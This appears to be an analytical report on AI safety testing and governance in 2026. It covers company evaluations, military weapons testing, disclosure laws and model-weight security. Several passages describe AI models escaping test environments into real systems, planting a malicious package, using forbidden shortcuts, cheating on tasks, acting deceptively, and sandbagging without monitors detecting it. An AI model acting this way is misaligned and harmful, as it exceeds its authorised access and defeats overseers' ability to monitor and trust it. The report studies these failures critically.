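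Amodei opposes a complete halt to AI development, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, and to set speed limits that prevent AI from improving itself without human guidance. Anthropic said it weakened its own policy because a careful company would lose ground to careless competitors. Binding limits would address that problem among American companies, but neither they nor a national project would bind developers in China. Amodei therefore also wants the United States to seek agreement with China on AI safety, and he welcomed a White House plan in September for a hotline the two countries could use to report AI incidents to each other.

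## Safety testing in AI companies and in military programmes

A delay makes a model safer only if its developers use the extra time to find and fix faults, which requires testing. AI companies test a model's general abilities and behaviour, mostly against standards they write themselves. The US military tests a particular system for a particular job, under rules set partly by Congress. OpenAI added checks in 2026 after its models broke into real computer systems, while the Pentagon recently cut most of the staff of its independent testing office and told officials to put AI into use faster.

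### How a company decides to release a model

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a good example of how a leading company tests a model. Testing starts with dangerous capabilities, such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of capability, High and Critical. The company won't release a model at the High level until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to sell it.

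OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains how Astra became the first model that the company rated Critical for cyberattacks. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test built from known security flaws. It might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI made a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it developed working attacks on both.

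Alignment tests examine how a model behaves when it has a chance to break the rules. In one, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and left forbidden shortcuts within reach. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to get into off-limits systems in 56 per cent of these tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which Astra's behaviour raised about half as many serious warnings as Sol's.

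A perfect score on such a test is hard to interpret, because a model may behave well only when it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning. Astra controls that reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to do badly on a test, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's abilities, tests and risks, to say that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with auditors who try to provoke bad behaviour.

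Some testers come from outside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would work in a secure area on its premises. Rules cover conflicts of interest, conversations with employees, disputes and publication. The arrangement gives the assessors far more access than a public website would, but OpenAI chose them and keeps the final decision on release.

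The developer can then combine its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Nuclear and aviation engineers have used safety cases for decades. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and said that making them as rigorous for AI would be difficult, since each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. OpenAI had begun to use them by November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

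OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. A model now has to pass one safety review before employees use it outside the research environment and another before the public does, and the people who decide at each stage are also responsible for the company's revenue.

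### Models that broke out of their tests

Several of the worst known failures of 2026 happened during testing, before the public could use the models. During a cyberattack test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI conceded in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not been monitoring every training run and test in which models used tools. It paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

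OpenAI now monitors far more of this work, using roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work itself. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. The company chose to take these measures itself. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

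The new monitors soon detected a research model gaining limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company now trains models without live internet access, has teams of models try to escape, and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

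OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. It was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. This is good evidence that a commercial developer's tests can stop a product, although the company lost only weeks and already had a strong model on sale.

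Anthropic had similar failures. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, disclosed between July and September, in which the company's Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. In one case a model put a malicious package in a public software repository. Anthropic blamed both the set-up and the models, which had discounted signs that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. UK government testers reported a separate incident with a Claude model, which shows that a state can find faults in models it neither owns nor develops.

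Meta has also disclosed a case, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, and Google confirmed that Gemini had entered companies' systems. California has sued OpenAI over what it counts as at least 80 escapes from testing environments.

These numbers can't be used to rank the companies by safety, because a developer that watches its models more closely will find more incidents. Companies also interpret their records differently. Anthropic told Axios in August that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). That claim is hard to accept without qualification, given Anthropic's own four incidents.

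The law has been slow to cover this stage of development. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released, but only in some cases to those it uses internally.

### How widely companies differ

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published results for many companies' models on the same test. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) records how often AI agents cheated in 25 scenarios:

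| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst model in the table cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. Private, for-profit companies built all five models, so ownership can't explain the gap. Differences between companies don't fully explain it either, since Google made both a model that cheated in 8 per cent of runs and one that cheated in 63 per cent. Cheating may be much rarer in everyday use, and the models might rank differently in other scenarios. But a single average for "private AI" would hide differences between models that buyers need to know about.

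OpenAI's low score came from the model it released after shelving GPT-6.1. That fits the idea that holding a model back gave OpenAI time to improve the next one, though nobody outside the company has tested the two side by side.

These differences also affect military customers. A soldier who switches from one company's model to another on the GenAI.mil portal may get a much less trustworthy assistant. An army that developed its own model would avoid this problem only if its developers were closer in skill to the companies at the top of the table than to those at the bottom.

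### How the US military tests a weapon

A weapons programme begins with requirements, which state what the system must do and in what conditions. In developmental testing, engineers then check whether the system meets its specifications. In operational testing, ordinary troops use it in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. Operational tests often reveal problems that engineers missed. In 2022, for example, the Pentagon's testers reported that an army combat headset made by Microsoft gave many soldiers headaches, eye strain and nausea. The army had it redesigned, and Congress withheld most of the money for buying more.

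Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 because it doubted that the armed services would judge their own weapons fairly. The services still run most of the tests. DOT&E approves the test plans for programmes on its oversight list and reports on the results to the defence secretary and Congress. By law a major weapon can't enter full production until the office has reported, but the Pentagon may go ahead even if the report is unfavourable.

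Military lawyers also review each new weapon to decide whether troops could use it within the laws of war. For example, a weapon that troops cannot aim at a military target would fail the review.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets additional rules for weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires realistic testing, and commanders must be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that, contrary to common belief, the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". A proposed weapon must pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption.

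The military's main policy on autonomy exempts cyber weapons, so it doesn't cover an AI that attacks computer networks. OpenAI gave Astra its strictest rating for that ability. The policy also doesn't normally require senior review for an AI that only recommends targets for a person to approve. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the policy has no testing procedures specific to newer kinds of AI.

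It is hard to tell how well the senior review works. Breaking Defense (2023) concluded that either no proposed weapon had ever required the review or every weapon that did had received a waiver, which the deputy defence secretary can grant for urgent military need. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days and give its reasons, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a 2026 presidential memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

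| | AI company | US weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Mostly the company | The armed services, the defence secretary and Congress |
| What the tests cover | General abilities and behaviour | One system doing a stated job |
| Who tests | Company staff and outsiders it invites | The services, with DOT&E overseeing listed programmes |
| Who decides | Company leadership | Defence officials, within laws and budgets from Congress |

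The military process has clearer standards and a tester with a legal duty to report to someone outside the organisation. But it was designed for machines that are dangerous mainly when somebody uses them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models caused harm while their developers were still testing them. A military programme that trained frontier AI would also need safeguards for that stage, which the weapons-testing rules don't provide. Armed forces already run networks cut off from the internet, which would help but might not be enough, since OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

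### Fewer testers and a faster timetable

In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered deep cuts at DOT&E. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justified the cuts on the grounds that some of the office's work was redundant, not required by law and a hindrance to getting the best weapons to troops quickly. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year. Senator Warren's office (2026) put the budget cut at almost 80 per cent.

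The order cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126, 106 of them filled, to 30. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that staffing had recovered to 45 by September 2025. The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 the next year. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 173 as the number before the removals, but GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives it as the total for 2025, which supports Military Times. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as being cancelled or finishing their tests.

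GAO found that the remaining staff had more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they didn't know well. The office closed the directorate that covered emerging technologies, though it set up a new unit for cyber. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects on a fast-track route that skips some of the usual steps for buying weapons. Its staff worried that the services might choose this route to avoid realistic tests.

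GAO found that the cuts to Defense Department testing increased risk, but it identified no case in which they had led to troops receiving a faulty weapon. The services still have their own testers. Former officials said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that weapons might reach troops sooner, but without an independent check. That loss could be serious for AI, because the services are under orders to adopt it quickly and so have less reason to look for problems.

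In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy lists test and evaluation among possible "blockers" to remove, along with contracting and hiring rules. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The department also wants to use companies' newest models within 30 days of their public release, and will make this a main purchasing criterion. In a speech reported by Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that barriers in testing now counted as "operational risks".

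The strategy leaves the laws on operational testing and the laws of war in place. The testing laws mainly protect buyers of major weapons, a category that doesn't include chatbot subscriptions. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, and its only legal protection is the duty to tell Congress about waivers. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the navy has since adopted the same preference for speed over alignment.

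Faster updates could sometimes make the military safer. An office that waited a year to replace GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra would have spent that year using a model that did much worse on OpenAI's alignment tests. But a newer model can be worse, as GPT-6.1 was. A 30-day deadline makes the Pentagon depend on the company to notice when this happens, and the company's results may not apply to a military version. The Pentagon has asked for models that rarely refuse and wants contracts that allow any lawful use, so its version could have weaker safeguards than the public version the company tested.

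Older testing methods would not solve this by themselves. GAO has urged the Pentagon to involve testers earlier, test repeatedly as a design changes and get continuous feedback from users, all of which would suit software. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations.

### What the military's record shows

The best-known failures of an automated American weapon happened during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado in March, killing both crew, and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing the pilot. The Patriot could identify threats and fire with very little human involvement, because incoming missiles leave only seconds to react.

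In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot missile system's performance in the Iraq war. Iraq had fired only about nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions, so even a tiny error rate was likely to kill friendly crews. The equipment for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones had performed badly. The board noted that it had also done so in many training exercises, but nobody had fixed the fault before the war.

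A similar accident happened in December 2024, when the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea. The two crew ejected and survived. The navy's investigation, published a year later, blamed poor training and judgement as well as faults in the ship's equipment for identifying aircraft and sharing data.

The public record for newer AI is thin and comes mostly from journalists, but it includes the kinds of fault that realistic tests are supposed to find. Soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps told Bloomberg in 2024 that people correctly identified a tank about 84 per cent of the time, while Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis system, did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Maven has probably improved a great deal since. Reuters reported that in a navy exercise off California in 2025, one drone boat stalled and another ran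 into it.

In *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for *+972 Magazine*, Yuval Abraham quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said that the army had used an AI system to mark thousands of men in Gaza as suspected militants. They said that the army approved the system after a check found it was right about 90 per cent of the time, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike. If their account is accurate, the army knowingly accepted an error rate of about one in ten when deciding whom to kill. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said that the system was a database for analysts.

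Outsiders can't tell whether military AI fails more or less often than commercial AI. Armed forces don't publish how many times they use a system, so known accidents can't be converted into a rate. Classified tests may have prevented many failures or missed many. Companies also choose what to disclose, but outsiders such as Gray Swan can buy access to their products and measure how often they fail, which they can't do with a military targeting system.

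### The argument that general models lower military standards

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that armed forces are giving up proven safety standards when they adopt general-purpose AI. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies. They start with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed methods for analysing the risks of nuclear power. Starr thought that engineers should calculate a risk and the public, through its institutions, should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which is close to the risks of everyday life.

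No public body has set such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West think that AI companies have filled the gap with their own standards, which the companies justify by citing a race with China. They also think that the companies have adopted terms from safety engineering and changed their meanings. A safety case traditionally shows that a system meets a limit somebody else has set for a particular use, but Google DeepMind's safety framework uses one to help set the target. In computer security, "red-teaming" is a staged attack that tests how well an organisation detects and responds to it, while in AI it usually means trying to make a model produce something harmful. An official who sees these familiar terms could assume that a model meets military standards when nobody has checked.

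Khlaaf and Myers West also object to general benchmarks. Aviation regulators certify each type of aircraft against rules for that type, not with a general test for vehicles. In the same way, a model's score on puzzles is weak evidence of whether it can safely help to choose targets. The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima in 2023 to work out how to evaluate generative AI. They complain that the task force tested capabilities instead of following traditional safety practice, and that it ended with a new rapid-experimentation unit whose testing methods remain unclear.

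They cite safety integrity levels, which engineers use to limit how often protective equipment may fail when someone needs it. The right-hand column below adds a standard statistical calculation. A system that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 tests in a row, so 300 straight passes give 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below 1 per cent.

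| Safety integrity level | Permitted failures when needed | Tests without failure to show the upper limit is met |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | About 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | About 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | About 30,000 |

Even GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate of 0.8 per cent would be 80 times too high for the strictest level. Cheating on a task isn't the same as a protective device failing, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale. A computer can easily run 30,000 tests, but they count only if they resemble real use and the model doesn't recognise them as tests. Testing must also start again with each new model, which makes the higher levels very hard to meet within a 30-day deadline.

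A low failure rate is not always enough, either. Two friendly aircraft were lost in about 41,000 missions, a rate of roughly 0.005 per cent. That is inside the strictest band, though many of those flights never passed a Patriot battery. This supports the view that an acceptable rate depends on the use.

Events since 2025 have strengthened parts of this argument and weakened others. The January strategy openly puts speed ahead of alignment, much as Khlaaf and Myers West feared. OpenAI has also admitted that its safety cases are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation, which is consistent with their criticism. But they treated many worries about what AI might do on its own as speculative, and in 2026 models broke into real systems without being asked to. Alignment tests are designed to detect that hazard, which traditional methods had no ready way to measure.

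Khlaaf and Myers West put most of the blame on AI companies, but the defence secretary cut the testing staff and issued the strategy. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also showed that pressure to accept more risk can come from the customer as well as the seller.

Defenders of military development can reply that armed forces have a stronger interest in reliability than most customers, because their own people die when equipment fails. Armed forces also have decades of experience testing dangerous machines and written standards for acceptable risk. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Rodriguez that militaries are often very conservative about such changes. He said that senior American officers generally want people to keep control, out of a healthy scepticism about AI.

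This reply is persuasive when a weapon goes through the full process. For example, testers reported that the headset made soldiers sick, and the army changed the design. The reply is much less persuasive when AI bypasses the process or a rival appears to be moving faster. Scharre quoted Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who worried about how the United States would respond if competitors handed decisions to machines that were worse than people but faster.

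Experience also can't help where nobody knows the right answer. Testers can try an image classifier on pictures of tanks, but they have no real surprise nuclear attacks on which to try a warning system. Scharre's example was VRYAN, a Soviet system from the 1980s that estimated how likely the United States was to attack. The KGB judged its agents by the information they sent in, so the agents sent in false reports. The attack never came, and the system's operators had no way to measure how wrong its estimates were.

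## What the public can learn and what spies can steal

Keeping an AI system secret makes its faults harder for outsiders to find, but may also make the system harder to steal. A proposal for more secrecy has to be judged on both effects. Armed forces usually keep the most secrets, but companies also keep many, and some civilian agencies publish most of what they do.

### What outsiders can find out

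The comparison below is between a model that a company sells to the public and one that an armed force has classified.

| Subject | Company's public model | Classified military model |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Anyone can buy access and test them | Officials' statements and occasional demonstrations |
| Test results | System cards and independent tests, in varying detail | Mostly classified, though some members of Congress can see them |
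| Incidents | Company reports, some of which the law requires | Visible accidents, leaks, and investigations published later, if at all |
| Training methods | Little for the best models | Almost nothing |
| Internal use | Little beyond what companies volunteer | Almost nothing |

Companies reveal much more than military programs do about abilities, test results and incidents, but only slightly more about how they trained their best models or use them internally. A company can use a new model in-house for weeks before anyone outside can test it.

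Armed forces can be secretive even about ordinary office software. Civilian US agencies publish yearly lists of their uses of AI, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to. The War Horse, a nonprofit news organisation, asked for records of how senior military officials use generative AI tools, and the department refused to disclose them. The dispute is now in court, according to Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026).

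### How much AI companies disclose

The most thorough measure of company openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at several American universities have compiled since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 items of information, with one point for each item a company adequately disclosed.

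| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | Not scored | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| xAI | Not scored | Not scored | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The drop in 2025 probably overstates how much companies changed, because the researchers made the test harder. They wrote 55 new items and left only nine unchanged. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74 per cent to 30 per cent in a year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

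Companies are most willing to publish what helps them sell. Of the 13 companies, 12 published tests of their model's abilities, but only four published the results of risk tests when they released the model, and three reported how well their safeguards worked. Few gave details of their training data, which copyright owners could use in a lawsuit.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a profit-seeking company can disclose nearly everything on the list. However, IBM said its model cost about $10 million in total, so it had much less to lose by helping imitators than a company that spends billions. IBM also sells mainly to other businesses, which may insist on knowing what they are buying.

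The index covers only companies, so it has no score for a state programme. A classified model would presumably score close to zero. A civilian programme could score far higher than most companies, since it would have no domestic competitors and no investors, but only if its rules required it to publish.

### Disclosure laws and their military exemptions

California, New York and the European Union have each passed laws requiring large AI developers to disclose some safety information, whether or not it helps them sell. California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's is the RAISE Act. The EU's is the AI Act, which is accompanied by a code of practice for general-purpose AI that companies can sign to show they are complying.

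| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Strictest duties apply to | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Broadly the same developers | Models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| The public gets | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same | A summary of training data, and summaries of safety documents where needed |
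| Deadline for telling officials about serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Officials learn more from these laws than the public does. In California, large developers must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The office keeps these summaries and the incident reports confidential, but from 2027 it will publish an anonymised yearly account of the incidents. Developers can also remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must say what kind of information they removed and why.

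Military systems fall largely outside all three laws. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems that people supply or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the supplier is a company or a state. Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells a chatbot to the public must still follow the Act even if an army also buys it, but a version built only for the army is exempt. If the army later lends its version to the police, the Act applies to that use.

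SB 53 excludes the lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Even without these exceptions, a US state generally can't regulate a federal agency without Congress's consent, so neither California nor New York could make the Pentagon publish a safety framework for a model the Pentagon had trained.

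Moving frontier AI to a defence ministry would therefore put it beyond the reach of these laws without any legislature voting to repeal them. If it moved to a civilian federal agency in the United States, state disclosure laws would no longer apply, but the Freedom of Information Act would. That act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, but not from companies, so outsiders would benefit if the agency released the records.

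### A voluntary review that nobody outside can read

Government involvement in private AI can limit openness even without a takeover. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs several agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department agency that collects foreign communications, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

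A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with anyone else. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. "Trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, get access next so they can use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses before the public gets it. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The order rules out using this process as a basis for mandatory licensing.

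The White House finished the detailed framework around 1 August and went through it with staff from large technology companies a few days later. Three people familiar with it told POLITICO that it would exempt models whose weights are public (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026) and on 13 October, when Conner noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

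The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies for the records on 1 September. Two weeks later the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these revealed the framework only "very partly". On 30 October the government refused to release the framework itself. Officials had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. No public version appears to have followed.

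The refusal did produce a list of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes. The list covers 30 records totaling 60 pages. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, and another is a seven-page draft of the order that discusses legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies about which trusted partners could use a model early. The government withheld these messages partly on the grounds that the names came from the companies' confidential customer lists. Because both the government and the companies kept the names secret, the public could not learn who was getting the most powerful models first.

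There are two good reasons to classify the test questions. If the questions became public, models might be trained on them, as may have happened with OpenAI's first cyberattack test of Astra, and the scores would mean little. Foreign governments could also learn from the questions which attacks American officials fear most. Neither reason obviously applies to the rules of the review, such as how a developer enters it, what the government may do with a model, and who can become a trusted partner.

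Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues on behalf of Protect Democracy that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them. The order itself makes participation voluntary, but companies may find it hard to refuse an administration that has already punished Anthropic over a contract, and nobody can check how voluntary the process is without reading the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the large companies saw the framework while developers of open models were mostly left out. The reported exemption for open models reduces the harm for now, though their developers can't see how secure it is.

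The NSA also sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that nobody outside the agency has the access and expertise to catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE, which already have security clearances and take no money from AI developers, check the assessments. It also proposes that a civilian standards agency publish the criteria for trusted partners. Both changes would take time, but neither would expose the test questions.

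Companies would have been no more open about their own review. The Freedom of Information Act at least forced the government to admit that the documents exist, and a judge may still require it to release some of them. The order is better evidence about security agencies than about state involvement in general, because a civilian regulator would have had fewer grounds for refusing.

### Five levels of protection for model weights

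Secrecy is supposed to keep AI out of the wrong hands, and model weights are the most obvious thing to steal. A thief who copies them avoids the cost of training and can remove the model's safeguards. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into the software that runs a data centre. They also defined five security levels, based on the kind of attacker each should stop.

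| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, a few weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gang or dishonest insider | About 10 people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading spy agency on a routine operation | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
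| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's advice includes keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer people reach them, and limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. The last measure works because the files are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a million megabytes. At a limit of one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy it, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, but said that its protections at the time were not meant to stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

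A classified project would have one clear advantage in preventing theft. A company that serves hundreds of millions of people has to keep its models on many machines that are constantly connected to the internet, while a military model with a few thousand users could run on an isolated network. A secret model would also be harder to copy by distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. The advantage would shrink if the military let hundreds of thousands of staff and contractors use the model, or if the state continued to sell a public version.

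### Have spies already broken in?

In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies on AI risks, claim that foreign spies have already penetrated the country's frontier AI companies. They interviewed current and former employees of these companies, as well as intelligence and security specialists, many of whom they don't name. Their sources described known weaknesses that companies hadn't fixed, and worried that China could pressure Chinese researchers through relatives at home. The claim is plausible, since spy agencies have strong reasons to try, but readers can't check most of the evidence.

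The publicly known cases are less dramatic. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum and took details of how the company designed its technology. OpenAI told its staff in April but did not tell the public or the FBI, and the *New York Times* revealed the break-in more than a year later. The company had decided that the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign state. It may have been right, but it was judging its own security failure, and no one outside the company checked its conclusion.

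In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Google's security had missed his simple methods for months. Ding copied information about Google's AI chips and data centres into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files, and uploaded them to a personal account. While he was in China promoting his own company, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he would seem to be at work.

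As far as anyone has reported, neither case involved stolen weights. The best-known leak of weights, in March 2023, did not involve spying. Meta had shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted it online. Every trusted partner who receives a copy of a model's weights is another possible source of a leak, although partners who only use the model over the internet never hold the weights.

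### One project to guard, or several

Forethought's research note on a single Western AGI project considers whether merging the companies would make theft harder. A single project would have fewer people, computers and buildings through which a thief could get in. But a project that openly aimed to beat China would give Chinese intelligence a stronger motive to attack it.

To compare these two effects with invented numbers, suppose that spies have a 20 per cent chance of stealing secrets from each of four companies in a given year, and that success against one doesn't affect their chances against the others. The chance that at least one company loses its secrets is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent. If the four merge and the spies' extra effort doubles their chance of success to 40 per cent, a theft is still less likely than before.

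But a thief who breaks into the merged project gets all four companies' secrets. The four separate companies would lose on average 0.8 companies' worth of secrets a year (4 × 0.2), while the merged project would lose 1.6 (4 × 0.4). Whether merging helps depends on how similar the companies' secrets are. If all four know roughly the same things, the first theft does nearly all the damage, and merging helps. If each has found improvements that the others lack, as the frequent changes in the lead suggest, a single break-in at the merged project would expose more.

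The real chances are also linked, because a method that works against one company may work against all of them, particularly if they use the same cloud software. This makes the companies' combined risk lower than 59 per cent, which weakens the case for merging them. A government could also improve security at all four without a merger by sharing intelligence about attacks and helping to vet staff.

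### How well states have kept secrets

The Manhattan Project is the obvious test of whether a state protects secrets better than a company, and it failed to keep the design of its bomb secret. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, began passing information to Soviet intelligence in 1941. He reached Los Alamos in August 1944 as part of the British team. British security officers knew of reports that he was a communist but cleared him, and the Americans relied on that clearance. In June 1945 he drove to Santa Fe and gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb, including its main dimensions. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, which was close to a copy of the American one.

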